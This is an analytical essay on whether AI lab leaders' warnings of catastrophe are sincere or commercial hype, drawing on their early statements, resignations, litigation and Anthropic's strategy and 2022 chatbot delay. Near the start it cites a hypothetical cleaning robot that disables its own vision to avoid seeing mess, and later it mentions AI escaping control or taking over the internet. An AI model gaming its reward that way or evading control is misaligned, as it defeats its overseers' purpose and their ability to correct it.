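In 2016, while at Google, he was one of the lead authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper used a cleaning robot to show how a machine might do harm by accident. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or it might disable its own vision if its reward depended on not seeing any mess. *Concrete Problems* deliberately avoided doomsday scenarios and argued that researchers could discuss accidents more precisely without them.

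By July 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that its safety team consisted of himself and the researcher Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He worried that more organisations would enter the field once they saw how powerful AI was, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the company's executives a presentation on preventing a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?", Hedley told the *New Yorker* in a passage that Alexander quotes.

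This last piece of evidence may be the most useful, because an internal presentation isn't meant to impress customers. It also shows that leaders of the same lab cared about very different things, so evidence about Amodei doesn't necessarily apply to Brockman.

Others have early records too:

- **Shane Legg**, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence two years earlier and ended it by urging people to prepare. In a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century.
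- **Elon Musk** compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014. He co-founded OpenAI the following year, and xAI in 2023.
- **Sam Altman** wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".
- **Demis Hassabis** has a thinner record from before DeepMind. The best-known early sign of his concern is that DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014.

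These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that the leaders made up the danger once they had something to sell. The MIRI conversation, for example, took place eight years before Amodei started building the product he would supposedly have been promoting.

Altman's case is less clear. When he wrote his blog post he was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and by May 2015 he was emailing Musk about setting up an AI lab to rival Google's. In June he said publicly that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may well have believed both claims, but he wasn't a disinterested observer even then.

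Early belief also doesn't rule out calculation in what somebody says later. People change their minds, and they can use a sincere belief to sell things. Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction. His 2015 post is therefore poor evidence of what he believed when he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026.

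Alexander goes too far when he says that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" all along. The general worry is the same, and Amodei's hope of getting labs to cooperate has barely changed since 2017. But *Concrete Problems* discusses accidents such as a robot knocking over a vase, while Amodei's September 2026 essay warned that AI might be able to take over the internet within a year. His record from 2013 makes it likely that he believes AI could be catastrophic. It isn't evidence that he is sincere about the timing, which makes a warning urgent and is the part that someone with a stake in the matter would be most tempted to distort.

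There is also a selection effect. In 2010 or 2015, hardly anybody founded a company to build human-level AI unless they already thought it was possible and would be enormously powerful, and people who think that are more likely to find it frightening. The founders' long records are therefore much stronger evidence of their honesty than of their accuracy. Similarly, most people who dug fallout shelters in their gardens would already have expected a nuclear war, so there would be little reason to doubt their sincerity, but polling them would be a poor way to estimate the chance of a war.

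### A plot with strange features

If warnings of doom were a good way to sell AI, more of the people selling it would use them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that worries about a takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, even though Huang was not warning of doom.

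Zuckerberg seems to have thought Musk's warnings were bad for business. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone them down, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Critics can answer that a start-up with no revenue needs attention and talented recruits, while a giant with billions of users mostly needs politicians to leave it alone. That could explain why Anthropic warns and Meta doesn't. It explains less well why Hassabis, as head of a Google-owned lab, and Kevin Scott, as Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement.

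Amodei also published his most hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for investors. Someone who believed that fear attracts money would have chosen another time. But a leader who sounds cheerful when he needs money may be choosing his tone to suit his audience, even if he means every word. The timing is therefore evidence against the claim that the warnings are hype meant to attract investors through fear, but it leaves open whether the leaders were promoting their companies in other ways.

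Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was no marketing stunt. He also said that many executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible and express fear elsewhere. A marketing campaign should do the opposite and sound more extreme in public than in private.

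Coxon is one witness, and he wanted people to take the danger seriously. But he was accusing his former employers of recklessness, and if he had heard them laughing about the danger in private, reporting that would have been far more damaging. He said instead that their fear was real.

The reaction from Coxon's colleagues doesn't look much like a campaign either. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). In Ng's version of the hype argument, each company promises that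 its own AI will be the safe one, but Hubinger said more or less the opposite about Anthropic a little over two months before it sold shares to the public.

### People who gave up money

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he refused, although Alexander says refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

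His refusal closely fits the definition of a costly signal. Someone only pretending to worry could have signed, kept the shares and found another well-paid job. After a public outcry that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel former employees' vested shares, so he lost less than he had risked. That hardly weakens the evidence, which depends on what he expected to lose when he decided.

Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Alexander says Coxon was "likely giving up millions of dollars in equity", but gives no exact figure. Coxon had spent three years researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, mostly at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so much of what he gave up was presumably shares he would have earned by staying. Those could still have been worth a lot, because a stock market listing was on the way. He also gained a huge audience, which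 someone who wanted fame might prefer to the money, though that would be a strange choice for a 27-year-old with one of the best-paid skills in the world.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit. He later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. After Coxon's resignation, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

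Alexander says there are dozens of others. A list like this is biased, because a researcher who quits in fear of extinction gets on television, while one who thinks the fear is overblown and leaves for a better salary doesn't. So we can't infer from the resignations how common the fear is inside the labs, but they do show that some well-informed people are afraid enough to give up their jobs.

The resignations are only indirect evidence about the people in charge, who didn't resign. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up $2 million is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it bears on Altman's sincerity only because the two worked at the same company and would have heard many of the same arguments.

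### Believing it and building it anyway

The case for sincerity is strongest for Amodei, who repeatedly expressed concern, both privately and publicly, starting long before he had a company. The case is good for Legg and weaker for Altman, whose public tone has changed a good deal. Musk's early warnings were plain, but he later started two labs. For all of them, there is much less evidence about what they do than about what they believe.

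Judd Legum, a journalist who writes about the power of the very rich, looked at Anthropic's conduct a week after Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), he called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that the company was restraining its own development. The evidence about 2013 does not rebut that criticism.

Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that a person worried about AI can have good reasons to keep building it. He rejects the idea that companies and employees who take the danger seriously must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness", whatever everyone else does. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded labs to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can stop close to the point of danger and use their lead for alignment research before less careful rivals catch up. A lab with a six-month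 lead would have six months to make its most dangerous system safe. Someone who accepts this plan could stay at Anthropic out of fear, so the fact that most worried employees haven't resigned is only weak evidence that they are pretending.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has admired Alexander since he was a teenager but finds the plan alarming. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he compares it with the openly domineering version, in which America's AI companies race ahead on the grounds that they are the good guys. He thinks the two differ greatly in tone but are much the same in practice, since both have the good guys build powerful AI as fast as they can. Until a lab pauses to use up its lead, an outsider can't tell from its conduct which plan it is following.

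## The view that leaders mean it but commercial pressure decides

Some critics accept most of the evidence that lab leaders sincerely fear AI. They think this fear gave the leaders a reason to found companies and build AI themselves. The companies then needed money, chips, staff and a position near the front of the field, and these critics think those needs now determine most decisions. If they are right, knowing what Amodei or Altman believes won't tell us much about what Anthropic or OpenAI will do.

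### How fear of a race starts one

OpenAI's beginnings show how the fear that the wrong people will build AI can lead to the conclusion that better people must build it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, opens with a message Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

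Getting there first is expensive. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. Musk thought it needed far more, writing in one email, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Few donors give away billions a year, but investors will put in that much if they expect a profit, so they want the company to sell products and win customers.

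After that, caution can put the lab behind its competitors. During an extra month of testing, a rival's model may be better and customers may switch. The founder can't dismiss this concern as mere greed, because a lab that falls behind loses the influence it was founded to have. So anyone who proposes a safety measure that would slow the lab down faces the objection that falling behind would also harm safety. Anthropic made this objection in the autumn of 2026, when it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei later agreed the company could have handled this better.

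The same reasoning also produces new labs. Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some added that Altman and Dario Amodei also clashed personally. OpenAI's founders had themselves distrusted Google, and Musk started xAI after falling out with Altman. Each group could sincerely believe that the world needed one more careful lab, even as the three new labs increased the competition.

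Before Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, met them and told them the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares recall this in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against pushing to make AI systems ever larger.

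### Motivated reasoning, and who stays

Motivated reasoning is the habit of judging evidence more leniently when it supports what we want to be true. Suppose Henrik has put his savings into a house on a cliff, and two surveyors inspect the cliff. One finds it stable, and Henrik accepts her report without checking it. The other finds it eroding, so Henrik looks up the surveyor's qualifications, reads about his methods and asks for another opinion. Each step is reasonable and Henrik lies to nobody, but he is much more likely to end up believing the cliff is stable than a stranger who read both reports with equal care.

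Running an AI lab involves many judgements of this sort. Leaders have to guess how reckless their rivals are, how soon Chinese developers might catch up, and whether an alarming test result reflects a real danger or a flaw in the test. Often nobody can check the answer at the time, and one answer usually lets the company carry on. A leader who leans slightly towards the convenient answer each time can sincerely arrive at a strategy that looks much like greed from the outside.

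The bias might show over a long run of close decisions, though not in any single one. A badly biased leader would hardly ever conclude that the evidence called for the expensive option, while an unbiased leader sometimes would. This is why Amodei answered the campaigner Nathan Calvin in October 2026 with a list of decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money.

A company can also drift without anyone's beliefs changing, because people who doubt the strategy tend to leave. Ivan Vendrov, one of those who left, recalls in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) the "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at Anthropic three years earlier. Suppose 40 of a hypothetical lab's 100 safety researchers have doubts, and half of the doubters quit within a year. Doubters then make up 20 of the remaining 80, so their share has fallen from 40% to 25%. Investors sort themselves in a similar way. Those who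 think a lab makes the world more dangerous can refuse to fund it, but if plenty of others want the shares, the lab loses little funding and ends up with backers who have fewer qualms.

Anthropic has also grown to more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It has also been losing support from outside allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

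But some doubters have stayed. Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public while leading Anthropic's alignment science, and Axios found many worried employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI in November. People who leave give up whatever influence they had. That is the usual reason for staying, and it is a convenient one for employees who own shares.

### Mission and money at OpenAI

Some of the best evidence of mixed motives comes from a private journal that Greg Brockman was writing in 2017. Brockman is the OpenAI executive who, by Hedley's account, kept asking how to raise more money. Musk's lawyers obtained the journal for a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission by turning it into a business.

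In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing over Musk's terms for control of the company, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He feared that accepting the terms would "nuke" both their freedom to choose and "the economics". That November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman wrote afterwards that if they became a b-corp (a business with a stated social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". Fortune (2026) reported these entries, and the judge quoted from the journal when she sent Musk's case to trial. By the time Brockman testified in May 2026, his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked him why he hadn't given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

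The journal is valuable because Brockman wasn't writing for customers or investors, though his opponent's lawyers chose which passages to read out. In another entry he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. He would have had little reason to scold himself in private if he thought the mission was a sham. The journal fits a man who believed in the mission, wanted to be very rich and could see that the two might conflict.

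OpenAI argued in its defence that nobody had ever promised it would remain a nonprofit for good, and that Musk sued because he couldn't have control. An email from November 2015, which OpenAI has published, gives this defence some support. In it, Musk suggested before the launch that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, however good that person's intentions. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) noted that he and Musk had also both wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive.

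The trial didn't settle who was right. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk's lawyer planned to appeal, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer told reporters the jury had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts", but the verdict addressed only whether he had sued in time.

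Altman is a harder case than Brockman. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a profile of him by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), OpenAI staff, including Amodei and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had compiled memos that the reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some board members took the memos as proof that nobody should trust Altman with a technology on which humanity's future might depend. Sutskever and Amodei compiled the memos before they began running competing labs, so commercial rivalry can't explain what they wrote, though personal grievance might.

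These are allegations about Altman's dealings with colleagues, and a man could mislead his board and still fear AI. But they weaken any argument that relies on his word. The view that a sincere leader gave way to commercial pressure fits the evidence about Brockman fairly well. For Altman, it assumes a sincerity that people who worked closely with him disputed.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is the sharpest attack of this kind. The Center for AI Safety released it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The same nonprofit organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning that recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems) could escape human control, while racing to achieve it first. It says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors,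 employees and the public, but has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

In its announcement, summarised in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center also said that Anthropic had pitched recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, had in February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. But Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

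*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Soares also signed, as did Connor Leahy, who had once kept his copy of GPT-2 private after talking to OpenAI. Other signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development.

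The signatories are too varied to all share one ulterior motive, but their objections may also differ. An accelerationist who resents Anthropic's support for regulation and a campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence can both sign a text that describes the company as power-hungry. Signing also requires almost nothing of them, and a few have commercial interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. A Fields Medal doesn't give a signatory inside knowledge of Anthropic, so the list is better evidence of how widely people distrust the company than of what it has done.

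The statement's criticism doesn't depend on Amodei lying. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned against a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is a fair description of motivated reasoning. The signatories grant that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single it out because it alone presents itself as a safety company. This is a reasonable complaint about hypocrisy, but it also gives companies an incentive to promise less, and they may do so, because they can't be accused of breaking promises they never made.

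Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had given a more mixed judgment three weeks earlier. He called Anthropic "a frustrating company" that sometimes does admirable things at substantial cost and at other times deeply disappoints him. His *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), published the week before, attacked the company for circulating a weak draft law in Congress. He doesn't think Anthropic's costly decisions were "nefarious schemes", but he suspects that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

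Mowshowitz concludes that a lab can be the best available and still not be good enough. How good it needs to be depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If that mostly takes competence and care, he thinks Anthropic could manage it after fixing some sloppy operations. If it is much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever lab leads. People who agree on the facts about Anthropic's conduct can therefore still disagree about whether to be glad it exists.

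In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares admits he isn't sure what people should do if they think the race can't be stopped. But he insists that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He faults Amodei for his response in a September 2026 interview, when Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he put the chance of things going wrong at "not all that high". If Soares is right, commercial pressure can make a sincere leader understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

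### The race to the top

Amodei defends competing as Anthropic's way of making AI safer, a strategy he calls the race to the top. Anthropic tries to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that rivals come under pressure to match its precautions. Rivals' recruits and customers ask why those companies lack the same safeguards, and lawmakers learn that the safeguards are affordable.

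In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that these forces are "hugely more effective" when the company applying them is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. There are good reasons to believe him. If a lab with mediocre models adopts strict safeguards, its rivals can blame the safeguards for the models' quality, which they can't do when the lab is winning. New dangers also tend to appear first in the most capable models, so a lab that has fallen behind studies them late. And politicians pay more attention to large companies. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

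The defence is even stronger considering what would happen without Anthropic. Many of its staff and customers, and much of its computing power, would presumably go to other labs, and the frontier might advance almost as fast under people who cared less about safety. A safety measure that made Anthropic fall behind could therefore make the world less safe, even if it made Anthropic's own models safer.

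Rivals have adopted some of Anthropic's practices. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its own safety framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Altman also matched Amodei's promise to let in embedded evaluators. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably caused improvements in some of its competitors' safety practices that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

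The safety frameworks are weaker evidence of Anthropic's direct influence, because governments were also asking for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and some would probably have written one even if Anthropic had never existed. The promise about evaluators is stronger evidence, since it was specific and came soon after Amodei's.

### What failure would look like

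A strategy of influencing rivals should lead them to make sacrifices. Rivals that publish frameworks but skip the expensive tests, or admit evaluators but show them very little, are only imitating caution. If a competitor delayed a profitable model to meet a standard that Anthropic had set and no government required, that would be strong evidence for the race to the top. Years without such a case would count heavily against it.

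Competition can also weaken a company's safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Ten months later Anthropic dropped its own commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who thinks the company always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about present harm, said it was shedding a "veneer of safety". Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Either way, Anthropic had set out to raise its rivals' standards but lowered one of its own in a competitive market, as critics of that strategy would have predicted.

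Anthropic may also speed up the race more than its example slows it down. Every strong Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry, which may be why Mowshowitz says Anthropic's very good models are "not entirely a good thing". The net effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Internal records would make the harm clear if they showed that rivals brought forward launches or cut short tests in response to Claude.

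Alexander's argument for building AI relied on the most careful lab getting far enough ahead to stop and work on safety. CA23 estimates that Anthropic is on course for a lead of less than a month. If that is right, the company has taken on the dangers of racing without gaining much time for safety work. It might still influence other labs by example, but they would overtake it if it paused for long.

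Almost any result can seem to support the strategy as Amodei states it. If rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, that can be taken to mean the plan is working, and if they don't, that Anthropic needs to be further ahead. The company could make the strategy testable by saying in advance which precautions it expects rivals to adopt, by what date, and what it will do if they haven't. That would also protect its leaders from motivated reasoning, since it is harder to explain away a failure they described beforehand.

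### Whether motives matter to the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think most of this argument about motives is irrelevant. They believe rushing ahead with AI is likely to kill everyone, and ask people to judge that claim by studying the technology. Whether chief executives talk about danger to attract investors or to look like "good guys" doesn't change how a superintelligent machine would behave. The danger could be real or imaginary whether or not the warnings are profitable.

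They have little faith in the executives. They point out that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he left out his 2015 warning about humanity's survival and listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation instead. They also cite people with no company to promote, such as Lina Khan, who put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 15% when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. In their view, a listener who thinks the heads of the labs are liars still has to deal with the arguments.

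They are right about general questions. Researchers don't need to know what Amodei earns to investigate whether a machine trained to pursue one goal might end up pursuing another, or whether people could correct a system much cleverer than themselves. An argument has the same premises whoever makes it, and anyone can check them. The same is true of reassuring arguments, and of those made by Yudkowsky and Soares, who are selling a book.

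For many of the claims that matter most to policy, outsiders depend on what the labs tell them. They can't see for themselves what an unreleased model can do, how it behaved in internal tests, which incidents the company left out of its reports, or how much of the company's research AI now does. A chemist can work out that chlorine is poisonous without knowing anything about a factory's owner, but may have only the owner's log to show how much leaked there last Tuesday, so it matters a great deal whether the owner is careful and honest. Amodei's warning that AI might soon be able to take over the internet rests partly on a general argument about where AI is heading. Its timing depends much more on what he has seen inside Anthropic, so that is where outsiders most need to know whether they can trust him.

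## The chatbot Anthropic withheld in 2022, and how little was expected of such products

Anthropic's defenders often cite a decision from 2022 as proof that the company will give up money for safety. It had a working chatbot months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and didn't release it. Amodei now says the delay probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. The decision is strong evidence that he took the danger seriously if he knew in 2022 that he was giving up so much, but much weaker evidence if he thought he was giving up very little.

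### The delay, month by month

Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, when the company was little more than a year old. That April it raised $580 million in a funding round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By the summer Anthropic had about 50 people, who were discussing on Slack whether to release the chatbot, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic*, a magazine article published the day the company listed on the stock market. Some employees worried that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots and might spend less time testing them. Amodei shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back.

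OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX collapsed. Over the following months, Anthropic let a few partners try Claude, including Quora, DuckDuckGo and Notion, which makes software for organising office work. It introduced Claude to the public in March 2023.

### How Anthropic has explained it

Anthropic's first public explanation seems to date from that same month. In its essay on its core views, Anthropic wrote that it had put safety research first, and was deploying Claude now because the best publicly available models had come closer to matching it. Just before that passage, it said that it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. The essay's account of the delay doesn't mention an arms race or lost sales.

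When a *Time* reporter asked Amodei about the decision in 2024, he said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," a remark Singh quotes.

By February 2026 he was putting it more strongly. On a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, he said Anthropic had feared that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. According to NDTV, he said the delay was "very commercially expensive" and that "we probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". He thought the world had probably "gained a few months" in return.

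The decision came up again when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Singh, in an article about how the company let ChatGPT go first, writes that the founders told investors there was one decision they were prepared to make again. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before a listing, Anthropic also warns buyers that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But the filing as a whole doesn't dwell on sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety", and playing down the danger too.

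Statements to investors are poor evidence of motive. A company that might put safety ahead of profit has a good legal reason to warn shareholders beforehand, so that they can't complain later that it misled them. But a company that never expected to do so might include the same warning on its lawyers' advice.

The main reason given for withholding the chatbot has stayed much the same since 2023: Anthropic didn't want to make other labs go faster. Amodei's emphasis on the cost came later, after ChatGPT had shown how much a chatbot could earn. His estimate may be right, but it measures what the delay cost, not what he expected it to cost when he chose it. The decision shows only that he was willing to give up what he expected to lose at the time, even if the actual loss was much larger.

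Anthropic may also have had a reason unrelated to danger. Summify's summary of an August 2025 podcast interview with co-founder Tom Brown gives two reasons why Anthropic held back the first Claude, which ran inside Slack. The company was unsure how the model would affect society, and it had "underdeveloped serving infrastructure", meaning that it wasn't yet equipped to run the model for large numbers of people.

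The dates give this second reason some support. Amodei said that once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic concluded that the race had started and "now we can release our model". Yet it didn't launch Claude publicly until about three and a half months after ChatGPT's release, even though the market was by then obvious and Anthropic's biggest backer had just gone bankrupt. If the safety reason lapsed on 30 November, something else delayed Claude after that, most likely that it wasn't ready for a mass audience. In that case it probably wasn't ready in the summer either. Anthropic could still have released a rough demonstration to a few thousand people, so the safety reason may also have been real, but Anthropic gave up less by holding Claude back if it couldn't easily have launched it anyway.

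### *Decoding Intentions*

The best-known argument that the delay showed good faith came from an OpenAI board member. Helen Toner worked at CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, and was also one of the directors who oversaw Altman. In October 2023 she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. They count a signal as costly if the sender would lose money, reputation or political standing by going back on it. CSET's summary of the paper divides such signals into four kinds:

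- **Tying hands** means making a commitment in public, so that breaking it is embarrassing. A lab does this when it promises to test its models.
- **Sunk costs** fall at the start, and the sender accepts them from the outset. An example is a large investment in facilities for testing AI.
- **Installment costs** fall in the future instead of the present. A lab that agrees to let outsiders keep verifying its claims will bear the expense and inconvenience for as long as the arrangement lasts.
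- **Reducible costs** also fall at the start, but the sender may be able to offset them later. A lab might spend heavily on making its models easier to interpret, for instance, and find that customers like them better.

Toner and her co-authors classed Claude's delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic accepted that it might lose future revenue. In their view, the company wanted to encourage responsible habits across the industry and didn't expect to win the money back through a bigger market share. They wrote that by waiting until another company had released something similar, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause.

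"Decoding Intentions" contrasted Anthropic's decision to withhold its chatbot with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a long public report on the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers liked the card, but the paper argued that it did little to persuade anyone else that OpenAI cared about safety, because ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it. After that launch, Google set up a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. Anthropic's employees had feared a race much like this in the summer of 2022, and that fear at least turned out to be well founded.

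But the paper's reading of the delay has gaps as an argument about motive. It relies on potential losses of revenue without establishing how large Anthropic thought they were, and by October 2023 the popularity of chatbots was common knowledge. It also assumes that Anthropic acted for the sake of industry norms, though a costly signal is supposed to help outsiders work out the motive.

The delay is also hard to call a signal, because hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Claude in 2022. Anthropic had made no public promise to withhold it, so it would have faced no penalty for changing its mind. The secrecy helps Anthropic's case in one respect, because a company that gives something up without telling the public can't be doing it for immediate applause. But Anthropic did tell the public in March 2023, the month it launched Claude, when a reputation for restraint had become useful.

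Altman thought the comparison in *Decoding Intentions* was dangerous for OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data that the company had used to build its technology. In an email that the *New York Times* saw, he told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic work about how hard it is for the public to judge what AI developers intend.

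What happened next is disputed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a report by Charles Duhigg of the *New Yorker*, whose source said that Altman spoke to directors one by one to get Toner replaced, and that when they compared notes, they found he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly conceded that he had been "ham-fisted", but denied manipulating anyone and regarded the discussions as normal boardroom debate. The board dismissed him that November, but he was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The following May, she accused him in an interview of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024).

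The quarrel over the paper was one of several disagreements between Altman and the board, but it shows that by late 2023 the head of a leading lab thought praise for a rival's caution could do his own company real damage. If a reputation for caution is worth that much, a calculating firm might hold back a product to earn one. That motive would have been much weaker in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT made the public interested in which lab was careful.

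### What OpenAI's staff expected

Several OpenAI employees have described what they expected from ChatGPT. The two sets of numbers in circulation come from different reports.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that some OpenAI employees had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. This account rests on the word of one employee. Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, reproduced the passage, which adds that OpenAI's president announced a million users within the first five days.

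The other figures come from The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, a December 2024 article that draws on interviews with four members of the ChatGPT team. It describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. Someone suggested a million, and others called that wildly optimistic.

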